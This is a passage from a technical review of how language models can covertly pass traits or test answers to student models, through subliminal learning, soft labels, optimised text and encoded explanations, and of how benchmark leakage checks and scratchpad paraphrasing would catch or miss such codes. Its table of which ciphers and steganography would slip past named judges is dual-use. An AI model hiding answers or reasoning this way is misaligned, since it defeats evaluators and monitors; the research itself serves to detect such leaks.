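A student language model can acquire a strong preference from its teacher even when the signal carries little detail. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, restricting the signal to a random subset of the thousands of coordinates the model uses to represent tokens. With 500 coordinates, students showed the preference about 88% of the time, close to the teacher's 90%. With only two to five coordinates, they still showed it 50% to 63% of the time, compared with about 3% for a model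 without the preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation that fits this finding. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers can add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. An instruction to love owls may act like such a vector, slightly changing everything the teacher writes, and the student may learn the same vector. A single fixed vector seems less likely to supply 500 unrelated answers, each relevant to only one question. The explanation may not be complete, since it does not account for the digit networks. There, a student that could adjust only the constant terms in its layers stayed near 10% accuracy.

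Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of an animal's name also raises the probability of certain numbers. Telling Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved one of these numbers made it more likely to name the associated animal. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. But Brockers and colleagues cite later work that challenges this explanation and finds that about 5% of the tokens carry most of the signal.

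Whatever the mechanism, transfer is often imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and found that students also became fonder of colours similar to their teacher's favourite. Preferences for similar colours tended to rise together early in training and separate later. Learning to like a similar colour is still a partial success, but a student that answers C when the correct answer is B gets no marks.

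The results also vary by trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training data. Lists of names passed on all nine animal preferences tested. Summaries passed on a preference for whales almost 100% of the time but never one for giraffes.

The fine-tuning method also has a large effect on how much of the teacher's preference the student picks up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights freely. The figure rose to 87% when they used LoRA, a common method that limits the changes to a few directions, and allowed only one direction per weight matrix.

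*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because other ways of restricting the changes training makes to the student, as well as more unique training examples, also strengthened the effect. They suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that the best amount of restriction depends on how complex the teacher's trait is. If so, the settings that work best for a love of cats could work badly for an answer key, because its answers follow no simple rule.

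Distillation can also improve a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. The student could already count letters to some extent, and improving that one skill helped with all 3,300 test questions, so it did not need to receive a separate answer to each.

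A teacher that has trained on a test may have learned its answers, but it may also have gotten better at its question format. If a student's score rises after distillation, either could be the reason, so the rise alone doesn't show that test answers leaked.

### Transfer between model families

Some preferences pass between unrelated models through text that looks normal. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports this for positive feelings about Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. In this variant, called phantom transfer, the teacher is instructed to like something and then answers everyday instructions. Rules and a judge model remove the answers that refer to it. Researchers tell the judge what the teacher was instructed to like and ask it to flag even subtle signs of that preference.

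The filters do not remove every trace of the preference. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, and their own results support this. They conclude that the preference probably crosses between model families because the ordinary meaning of the filtered text still reflects it slightly. In their own experiments, they also found weak transfer between different base models.

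A fondness for the UK can show in a writer's tone or choice of examples. A test answer, such as B for question 17, wouldn't naturally affect either, so there is less reason to expect it to pass between model families in the same way.

### Memorised answers in soft labels

A student can learn test answers much more easily when it trains on soft labels, the teacher's full set of probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová studied this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025; ICLR 2026), using facts that have no pattern so the student could not infer them from other facts.

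The experiment closest to a language model used 6,000 made-up sequences such as "429_3507_345", each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A GPT-2 teacher memorised the class of every sequence. GPT-2 students then trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and were tested on the rest. The table shows the results, with the number of correct answers calculated from the accuracy.

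| Sequences the student trained on | Sequences held out | Accuracy on held-out sequences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 21% | about 1,020 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 52% | about 1,570 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 65% | about 780 |

Guessing would give 0.1%, or between one and five correct answers. Because the assignments were random, better general skills could not have helped, so the students must have received information about the specific answers. In the second row, they received well over 10,000 bits, more than ten times the amount needed to encode the 500-question answer key.

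A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher is a linear classifier with 1,600 weights $w$. Given an input $x$, it computes $z = w \cdot x$ and chooses one class if $z$ is positive and the other if it is negative. An ordinary label gives the student only the sign of $z$. If the student gets $z$ itself, each training example is an exact equation for the 1,600 unknown weights. Once it has 1,600 independent equations, it can solve for all of them:

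$$Xw = z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = X^{+}z$$

Here each row of $X$ is one input, $z$ is now the list of the teacher's outputs, and $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$, which solves the equations. A student with the teacher's weights can reproduce all the teacher's answers, including those to questions the student wasn't trained on.

Behrens and Zdeborová found this. The student saw 80% of about 2,000 examples the teacher had memorised, which gave it slightly more than 1,600 equations for the teacher's weights. It reached 99% accuracy on the held-out examples. Even with too few equations to recover the weights, the student could do somewhat better than guessing, because the teacher stores all its answers in the same weights.

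The amount that leaks depends on the *temperature*, a number $\tau$ that controls how evenly the soft labels spread their probability. If the teacher gives class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, its soft label is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a teacher's scores for four options are 8, 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 97.9%, 1.8%, 0.2% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 10, they are about 37%, 25%, 21% and 17%. At the higher temperature, the differences between the unlikely options affect training much more, and these differences carry information about the teacher's other answers. At a very low temperature, the soft label is almost the same as an ordinary label, and the leak disappears. When the researchers set the smallest probabilities in each soft label to zero, students did worse on held-out examples.

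Another experiment used addition modulo 113, in which results start again from 0 after 112. The teacher trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. The researchers stopped its training after it had memorised these sums but before it learned the general rule. Students then trained on the teacher's soft labels, at a temperature of 10, for some of the 3,830 sums. With enough of these labels, the students correctly answered all the other sums the teacher had memorised, but they did no better than the teacher on sums it had not trained on.

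An evaluator who tested such a student only on the memorised sums would think it had learned to add. The soft labels had even prevented it from learning the rule, since students trained at a very low temperature could discover the rule given enough examples.

These experiments used small models and artificial data, and the student trained on examples from the same set that the teacher had memorised. They do not show how much would leak if the student trained on a different subject.

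### Laundering a benchmark

In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov and colleagues' student model scored 74% on GPQA Diamond after training on medical exam questions, a different subject from the test's. The student was a two-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The same method raised its score on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of general knowledge, from 25% to 62%. When it trained on reading-comprehension questions instead, it still scored 69% on GPQA Diamond and 47% on MMLU-Redux.

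To test how much the subject of the questions mattered, the researchers replaced parts of the medical questions with meaningless characters. The teacher then supplied soft labels for the altered questions as before.

| What the student trained on | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Original medical questions | 75% |
| Original questions, random characters as answer options | 57% |
| Original questions, identical answer options | 50% |
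| Random characters for questions and options | 49% |
| The same repeated letter for all questions and options | 29% |

Even random characters as input almost doubled the score, from about 26%. As in the digit experiments, the input served mainly to draw out information about the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues also count the 29% in the last row as above chance. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a student guessing at random would quite often score that high.

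The leak persisted when students learned less, or less directly, from the original teacher. When the teacher's soft labels made up only a tenth of the training loss, the student still scored 48%. With 500 training questions instead of 20,000, it scored 49%. When each student became the teacher of the next, the score was still 72% after five generations trained only on soft labels.

Larger, more modern models gained less. Llama 3.2 students with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 36% and 39% on GPQA Diamond after training on the medical questions. Mansurov and colleagues don't report what the same models score without a contaminated teacher, so it is unclear how much of these scores came from the test. The very high scores may depend on the small BERT student having the same design as its teacher. When the teacher had 12 layers instead of two, the student's score fell from 74% to 59%, still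 far above chance.

All these students received numbers, and none had to read or decode text from the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues propose studying whether a teacher could covertly encode test data "using transformations such as ROT-13" for a student to decode.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the 2026 study in which teachers wrote number sequences, came closer to testing that question because some of its students trained only on text from the teacher. The student of a contaminated teacher scored only 1.5 points higher than the student of a clean one.

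### Writing a picture into a student's weights

The text in these experiments was whatever the teacher happened to write. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write text that would have a precise effect on a student. The model, a Llama 3.2, rephrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 then trained on the rephrasings in the normal way. They aimed to make the changes in one small patch of GPT-2's weights form an image of the number "67".

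The image was 6 by 7 pixels, with one weight for each pixel. A pixel was light or dark depending on whether training had raised or lowered its weight. The rephrasings therefore had to push 42 particular weights in the right directions while still looking like ordinary encyclopedia text.

One way to train the writer would be to generate a whole dataset, train GPT-2 on it and reward the writer according to the image. But this gives only one score for tens of thousands of texts, with no sign of which ones helped. Thrush and colleagues found a way to score each text separately. They gave text $i$ a weight $w_i$ in GPT-2's training loss and set all these weights to 1, so that they did not affect the training. After training, they calculated how the quality of the image, $\Phi$, would have changed if that text had counted slightly more:

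$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal A(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

Here $D$ is the set of rephrasings and $\mathcal A(w, D)$ is GPT-2 after training on them. To find $r_i$, the researchers had to trace the effect of each text back through the whole training run. Reinforcement learning then made the writer more likely to produce texts with high $r_i$.

After 40 rounds of this, GPT-2 could train on rephrasings of new articles and end up with a perfect image. The rephrasings still looked normal. A larger experiment with 200 rounds produced a 21-by-21-pixel QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once and did not test the writer separately on new articles.

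The method needs a lot of text and computation. Each round used 98,304 rephrasings and 96 training steps for GPT-2. In total, the "67" took about 3.9 million rephrasings and the QR code about 19.7 million. Even with a fully trained writer, GPT-2 had to train on 98,304 texts to learn the image, or about 2,300 texts per pixel for the "67" and 220 per pixel for the QR code.

The method also depends on how the student is trained. The researchers got a perfect "67" only when they traced the effects through all 96 steps and used Adam, a common training algorithm, and this took two attempts. SGD, a simpler algorithm, did not work, although their mathematical proof assumes it.

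The QR code has 441 pixels, so ordinary-looking text can control hundreds of chosen details in a student's weights, which is not far from the 1,000 bits of the answer key. But the code's message is much shorter than 441 bits because a QR code contains fixed patterns and error correction. GPT-2 could not use the image to answer a question, and the researchers could see it only by comparing the weights before and after training.

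Thrush and colleagues came closer to passing on a test answer in a further experiment, in which they rewarded the writer for text that made a student better at predicting one string of 32 random characters. They did not show the writer the string, and none of its early texts contained it. After longer training, the writer learned to include the string in its rephrasings.

The writer learned the string from the reward alone, so a developer who keeps the test out of a teacher's prompt may still leak it by rewarding the teacher for the student's performance on the test. But the writer put the string openly into the text, where an evaluator could find it with a simple search. The reward did not penalize this, and writing the string out is the most direct way to teach a student to predict it.

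### Specific answers through text alone

The best evidence that specific answers can pass to a student comes from soft labels. Text reveals far less about the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that training on the test has raised the teacher's probability for a word from 20% to 21%. A soft label shows the new value directly. To estimate it from text to within about half a percentage point, a student would need to see the teacher choose a word in the same context about 6,400 times. A student can also combine weak evidence from many different sentences, which may be why more unique examples strengthen subliminal learning.

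Traits pass well through text because a trait has the same small effect on thousands of sentences, so the student sees it repeatedly. To learn an answer key, the student would have to separate hundreds of different small effects, one for each question. The most direct evidence that a student can do this is the small difference in the number-sequence experiment, which could easily be chance.

The "67" experiment shows that ordinary-looking text can carry many specific details if a developer optimises it for one student. Thrush and colleagues' method works for any target that changes smoothly with the student's weights, so a developer could in principle target the student's error on a set of test answers and penalise text that states the answers. They did not try this, so it is unknown whether the writer would produce rephrasings that teach the answers without stating them, or how many texts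 the student would need.

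## How hidden answers mislead evaluations that score a text by its reader

In the "67" experiment, researchers rewarded a writer for how its texts affected a student. Some evaluations similarly score an explanation, a lesson or a chain of reasoning by how much it improves a reader's performance, so a code that the reader can decode raises the score just as good teaching would.

These evaluations grew out of research on explaining models' decisions. Suppose a classifier labels a film review as negative and a program explains why. A person who has read a good explanation should be able to predict the classifier's output, a property that researchers call *simulatability*. They often replace the person with a second model, the simulator, and measure its accuracy over $N$ cases:

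$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb 1[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's output. Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts $\hat y_i$ correctly from $x_i$ and $e_i$, and 0 otherwise.

The formula doesn't measure how the explanation helps. "The acting is wooden" may leave the simulator uncertain, since some critics forgive bad acting. The single word "negative" always gives it the answer, and so does ARTNGVIR, the same word in ROT-13, if the simulator can decode it. The encoded word then scores at least as well as the genuine explanation.

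### Testing the explanation on its own

An early attempt to correct for this came from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They used common-sense questions and a task about how two sentences relate, both with explanations that people had written. Their simulator, a T5 language model, predicted each output three times: from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted the case as leaking. They then measured the gain from the explanations separately in the non-leaking group (0) and the leaking group (1), and averaged the two:

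$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

The two groups count equally, whatever their sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$. Otherwise the leaking group would dominate, because even human explanations leaked the answer for about 85% of the common-sense questions and 97% of the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues don't consider a leak a fault in itself, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious.

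Suppose a teacher writes a short explanation for each question in the 500-question test, and 450 of the explanations contain the answer in a form the student can read.

| Group | Questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 450 | 180 (40%) | 450 (100%) | 60 points |
| Not leaking | 50 | 20 (40%) | 25 (50%) | 10 points |
| All | 500 | 200 (40%) | 475 (95%) | 55 points |

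The leakage-adjusted score is (60 + 10)/2, or 35 points, which is lower than the unadjusted 55, but 30 of the 35 points still come from the leaking group. The 10-point gain in the other group better measures how well the teacher explains.

The adjustment made a large difference. One model wrote explanations after it had chosen its answers. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the answers to the common-sense questions with these explanations and 90.1% with human explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human explanations scored 14.7.

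However, the test missed many leaks. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role for 600 cases. In 87 of the 214 cases that the T5 model had classed as non-leaking, they could predict the output from the explanation alone. Asking people to grade the explanations would not have solved the problem either, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

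A code that requires the question would also get past this test. Suppose each explanation contains the answer letter, shifted by the number of words in the question. The simulator cannot decode the letter from the explanation alone, so the case counts as non-leaking. When the simulator also has the question, it can decode the letter, and the resulting gain is counted in the non-leaking group, which an evaluator would trust most.

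Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that increase

$$\alpha \log p(\hat y \mid x,e) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y \mid e),$$

where $p$ is the simulator's probability for the correct output and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Explanations do best here if they reveal the answer only in combination with the question. That describes a good explanation, but also a code whose key is in the question. In one case the training reduced the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75%. Hase and colleagues do not report any codes, but their test for leaks could not have found one of this kind.

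### Removing the explanations before the test

One way to deal with such leaks is to give the student the explanations only during training, as Pruthi and colleagues do. They score the explanations by comparing this student's accuracy on new examples with that of a student trained on the teacher's outputs alone.

In one experiment, people had highlighted the passages in film reviews that supported each review's verdict. A student model trained on 600 reviews predicted 75.5% of the verdicts correctly. When the training also steered its attention towards the highlighted words, it predicted 81.5% correctly. With 1,200 reviews, steering attention raised accuracy from 81.1% to 84.0%.

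This design defeats what the researchers call a Trojan explanation, such as one that highlights the first word of a review if the verdict is negative and the second if it is positive. The student gains nothing from this code because it already has the verdict in training and gets no explanations at test time. A code whose key is in the question fails for the same reason.

Pruthi and colleagues also point out that an explanation listing all the teacher's weights would let the student copy the teacher perfectly. They therefore allow only formats people can understand, such as highlighted passages, and use several students with different designs, which cannot simply copy the weights.

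Neither rule stops a teacher that knows the test items from putting the answer to question 17 in its explanation of an unrelated training example. Highlighting could also hide answers. There are about $1.6\times10^{27}$ ways to highlight 20 words in a 200-word review, so each review could carry about 90 bits, and a dozen could hold the whole 1,000-bit answer key. But the student would have to memorise and decode the message, which a student that learns only which words to attend to would not do. A plain "Question 17: Paris" in a written explanation is a more realistic danger, because a language model can memorise it during fine-tuning. The problem did not arise in the original experiments, where the explanations came from people or from fixed formulas with no access to the test.

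Later, *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the program that produces the explanations so that students trained on them would better predict the teacher's outputs. The students consistently did so on both text and images, and the explanations resembled human ones. But if this training measured the student on the final test questions, the answers could leak into the explanations, just as one writer learned a string of random characters from its reward.

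### Answers encoded in the choice of evidence

Highlighting can also encode an answer unintentionally. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks the parts of an input that matter and a predictor that works out the label from those parts alone. With one such method, L2X, the selector picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy.

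One pixel of a handwritten digit shows almost nothing about which digit it is. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected, and the predictor had learned to decode that position. Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution when the input determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as labels, and the training penalises larger selections. Retraining a predictor on the selected pixels does not expose the code, because the new predictor can learn it too.

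Their remedy, EVAL-X, is a reader that trains without the selector. It learns to predict labels from inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each part:

$$\max_{q}\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{r\sim\mathcal B(0.5)}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

Here $r$ records the coin flips, $m(x,r)$ is the partly hidden input and $q$ is the reader's probability for the label. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible parts are unrelated to the label, so the reader can learn only from what those parts contain. If the reader predicts the label poorly from the parts the selector chose, the original predictor was probably relying on a code.

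EVAL-X can miss a hidden answer if the selector encodes it using associations that the reader has learned from real data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, started with a classifier that judged 92.5% of film reviews correctly. For each review, they highlighted the words most typical of reviews with the classifier's verdict, using no other information about how the classifier had reached it. EVAL-X recovered the correct label from ten such words 83.7% of the time, and from 100 words 92.4% of the time. Hsia and colleagues counted an encoding as detected if accuracy fell by more than 10%, so both encodings went undetected.

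These words are real evidence about the review, and any reader would understand them, but they were chosen to support a verdict already reached. A teacher with an answer key could similarly write study notes that include only the facts that favour the correct option.

Hsia and colleagues also searched for words that would make EVAL-X output a chosen label. One word was enough when they had access to its weights. Without that access, they trained four similar readers and combined their votes, which let them pass with 50 words. An independent reader therefore offers less protection if the writer knows which reader the evaluator will use or can build a close imitation.

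### A definition of encoding

What these examples have in common is that the choice of evidence reveals more than the evidence itself. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this into a definition. Let $v$ be the set of words that an explanation selects, $x_v=a$ the statement that the input has the words $a$ in those places, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the explainer selects $v$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

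$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, even someone who knows the selected words could predict the label $y$ better by also knowing that the explainer had selected them.

Puli and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, using short made-up reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and for all the words it had based its choice on. In this example, it selected only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it", and only "resplendent" when it ended with the instruction.

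Suppose both endings are equally common, and each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad. A reader who knows only that "hollow" follows "the movie was" can be 75% sure that the movie was bad. The word describes the movie in half of the reviews, and in the other half it describes the day, but the movie is still bad half the time. If Llama 3 always selects the word that describes the movie, the probability rises to 100% once the reader also knows that it selected "hollow", because the selection reveals the ending without quoting it.

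To detect encoding, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb E_{(v,a)}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v=a)\big]$$

The EVAL-X score is an average log-probability, so 0 is perfect. The penalty is the average information that the act of selection gives about the label, and the researchers set its weight $\alpha$ to 20. With two equally common labels, a reader who ignores the explanation and gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. Explanations without encoding cannot score below that, apart from estimation errors.

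They tested both scores on pictures made of four patches. Two patches showed animals, and the colour of the other two determined which animal gave the picture its label, "dog" or "cat".

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that decides the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that decides the label | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
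| A patch whose position stands for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the third explanation above the second, although the third encodes. STRIPE-X scores both encoding explanations below −0.69. It also detected encoding in REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues had designed to avoid it. When limited to a single patch, REAL-X chose the same one as the third explanation in every picture.

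Llama 3's explanations scored −2.78. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. This is good evidence that a language model's explanation can encode an answer even when the model is prompted to list everything it used. The reviews were artificial, though, and the result is not evidence that the model intended to hide anything.

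STRIPE-X works for explanations that select parts of an input, so it does not apply directly to study notes. Puli and colleagues leave free text to future work. They also leave out explainers that have seen the correct label, as a teacher with an answer key has. The steganographic gap described earlier applies to free text, but it requires a second reader that does not know the code.

More recent work on free text changes the question that the reader has to answer. In their tests, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had a model answer a question and explain its answer. For example, it might judge whether a patient has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, then predicted what the first model would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. The predictor always saw the original question and answer, and it made its prediction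 once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This share ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. An explanation that only encoded the original answer would score zero, because the predictor already had that answer. The gains are also unlikely to come from a private code, since the researchers averaged over five predictors from different model families. But a model given the second question in advance could hide its answer to that question in the explanation, so this design too depends on keeping the test questions secret.

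### Leakage checks in current benchmarks

Recent benchmarks for AI teachers and reasoning models use simpler checks. In the audit by Cupiał and colleagues, a judge flagged at most 5% of teacher replies as containing confidential information that "trivially helped" the student. The audit tested a single student, Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics and a set of language puzzles called Linguini. Leaks were rarest when the teacher could not access the answer.

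A leak rate of 5% per reply could still matter, because a student that fails nine times receives nine replies. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of such students would receive at least one leak. In a separate experiment on Linguini, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. The teacher may have used the answer to give better hints, but the audit cannot rule out that leaks caused much of this gain. The judge also saw only one reply at a time, so it could have missed an answer that the teacher revealed over several replies.

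Cupiał and colleagues withheld the answer from the teacher in their main experiments. This is a stronger safeguard than the audit, but a capable teacher can often work out the answer itself. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the teachers, solved 55.5% of the competition problems at the first attempt when it took the student's role.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) scored written reasoning by how much it helps weaker models. They cut off the reasoning of 12 models at various points and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from there. The main score is the small models' average accuracy across all cut-off points. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (the US law school admission test).

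A small model can score well on this measure by copying an answer already stated in the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues therefore built detectors for the first statement of the correct answer and calculated a second score without the passages containing that statement. For MATH, the detector searched for the answer in set phrases such as "the answer is". For GPQA and the LSAT, a language model read each sentence in context and identified which option, if any, was stated as correct. They checked the detectors against sentences they had labelled by hand.

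| Test | Labelled sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 37 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LSAT | 68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that state the answer, recall is the share of answer-stating sentences that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two. The detectors therefore missed 14% to 29% of plainly stated answers. The GPQA figure is very uncertain because only seven of the labelled sentences stated an answer.

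Removing the detected answers changed some rankings considerably. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Its reasoning had apparently helped the small models partly because it contained the answer. The overall order changed less. The rank correlation between scores before and after removal was 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on the LSAT.

*TeachBench* withholds the target questions from the teacher. It uses 1,089 questions in seven subjects from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The teacher discusses the relevant syllabus points with the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for up to 30 turns. The student then answers the target question with the whole conversation in its prompt.

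In mathematics, just listing the relevant points in the student's prompt raised its accuracy by 4.37 percentage points, while the best teacher, Qwen3-235B, raised it by 7.63. The difference is only about five of the 166 questions. The questions come from C-Eval, a public collection, so a teacher could have seen them in training and might recognise one from the points it covers. If it remembered a handful of answers and passed them on, that could account for the whole difference, although there is no direct evidence that this happened.

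In some versions the teacher also gets example problems, which another model finds on the web or writes. Its instructions forbid reusing exam questions, but the later review checks only relevance, correctness and difficulty. The teacher had no example problems in the experiment that produced the 7.63-point gain, so the gain does not depend on them.

### Which codes would get through

None of these three benchmarks reports a test with planted codes, so how well the checks would work against a code has to be inferred from their design.

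| Check | ROT-13 | Steganography |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads each reply (Cupiał and colleagues) | Probably caught | Probably missed |
| Phrase search on MATH (Roytburg and colleagues) | Missed if numbers are spelled out | Missed |
| Judge reads each sentence on GPQA and LSAT (Roytburg and colleagues) | Probably missed | Missed |
| Teacher never gets the questions (*TeachBench*) | Missed if the teacher knows them from training | Missed if the teacher knows them from training |

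The judge in the first row is given the solution, and models in 2026 can usually read standard encodings, so it should detect a string like CNEVF. But an answer hidden in line breaks or in a choice between synonyms would look like ordinary feedback.

The phrase search would still find some answers in ROT-13, because the cipher leaves digits unchanged and one search rule looks for the number on its own. It would miss FRIRAGRRA, the ciphered form of "seventeen". The judge for GPQA and the LSAT would probably overlook a ciphered conclusion, because it has to give its verdict as a single character, and models decode ciphers much less reliably when they can't write out their reasoning. However, the small models that continue the reasoning probably could not read the ciphered conclusion either, in which case it would not raise the score.

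The leakage test of Hase and colleagues instead depends on what a reader can do with the text. It counts a leak if the simulator, the model that checks for leaks, can read an answer from the explanation alone, whether the answer is in plain words, in ROT-13 or in the spacing. This works only if the simulator can read everything the student can. A weaker simulator, or one without the student's key, would miss answers hidden in ROT-13 or in the spacing.

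One of Roytburg and colleagues' analyses also works without recognising a code. They reasoned that if some models' reasoning helps mainly because the answer is easy to copy, the same models should do the most harm when their answer is wrong. The small models did score 33 points lower on average after wrong reasoning, but the models whose correct reasoning helped most tended to do the least harm when wrong, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. This is evidence against copying as the main explanation for the rankings. The same comparison would work for a coded answer, because a student that decodes and copies a wrong answer gets the question wrong. However, a comparison of 12 models' average scores is too coarse to show whether one of them occasionally hides an answer.

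## What has been observed in existing models that were not asked to hide anything

Most of the codes described so far exist because researchers asked for, planted or rewarded them. There is less evidence about what models do when nobody wants them to hide anything, and it comes from studies of models' written reasoning, attempts to recover secrets from unrelated text, and cases of cheating that evaluators caught.

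### Rewording a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working in a scratchpad before they answer. A model could store information in how it writes the scratchpad, for example by using a numbered list when an intermediate result is even and a bulleted list when it is odd. It could later check the list type to recover whether the result was even or odd, while a person would see only ordinary mathematics.

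In 2025, Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the wording of a model's scratchpads carried hidden information that a student model could use. He took 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, before any reinforcement learning. One copy trained on the original scratchpads and the other on the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the copy trained on the reworded scratchpads should have done worse.

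The two students' scores on competition problems from MATH differed by only about 1.4 percentage points. Leaving the scratchpad empty lowered the score by more than 50 points. A student that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering also did poorly, so the reasoning did more than give the model extra room to compute.

Rewording might leave part of a code intact, so Roger also estimated how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. From reading the reworded scratchpads, he judged that at least a fifth of any link between wording and meaning must have been broken. If destroying a fifth of the hidden information costs 1.4 points, destroying all of it would cost at most

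$$\frac{1.4}{0.2} = 7 \text{ points.}$$

Roger calls this a rough sketch. It assumes that losses add up evenly, although a small part of the reasoning may provide most of the benefit. The result is also sensitive to the measured difference. Under the same assumption, a 5-point difference would allow for 25 points of hidden reasoning.

Rewording may destroy less than the assumed fifth of the code. Anwar and colleagues adapted Roger's rewording prompt and tried it on six codes they had planted in loan summaries. Trained readers could still decode five of the six, with accuracies between 84% and 100%. One of these five was a choice between numbered and dashed lists, which they read correctly 96% of the time. If a code survives rewording, both students can learn it, so their equal scores are not evidence that it is absent. But Anwar and colleagues used a Qwen model to reword loan summaries, and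 Claude may have removed more from the mathematics.

Roger's paraphraser came from the same model family as the model under test, so it might have recognised a code and preserved it. He thought this very unlikely but agreed that a different paraphraser would be better. The task also gave the model plenty of room to reason, so there was little pressure to compress its reasoning into a code. Shorter scratchpads would be a harder test.

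A more direct method is to reword each paragraph while the model is still thinking, so that it never gets to use its own wording. Roger tried this informally and accuracy fell. However, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered accuracy by 7 points, so the unfamiliar format may explain the fall.

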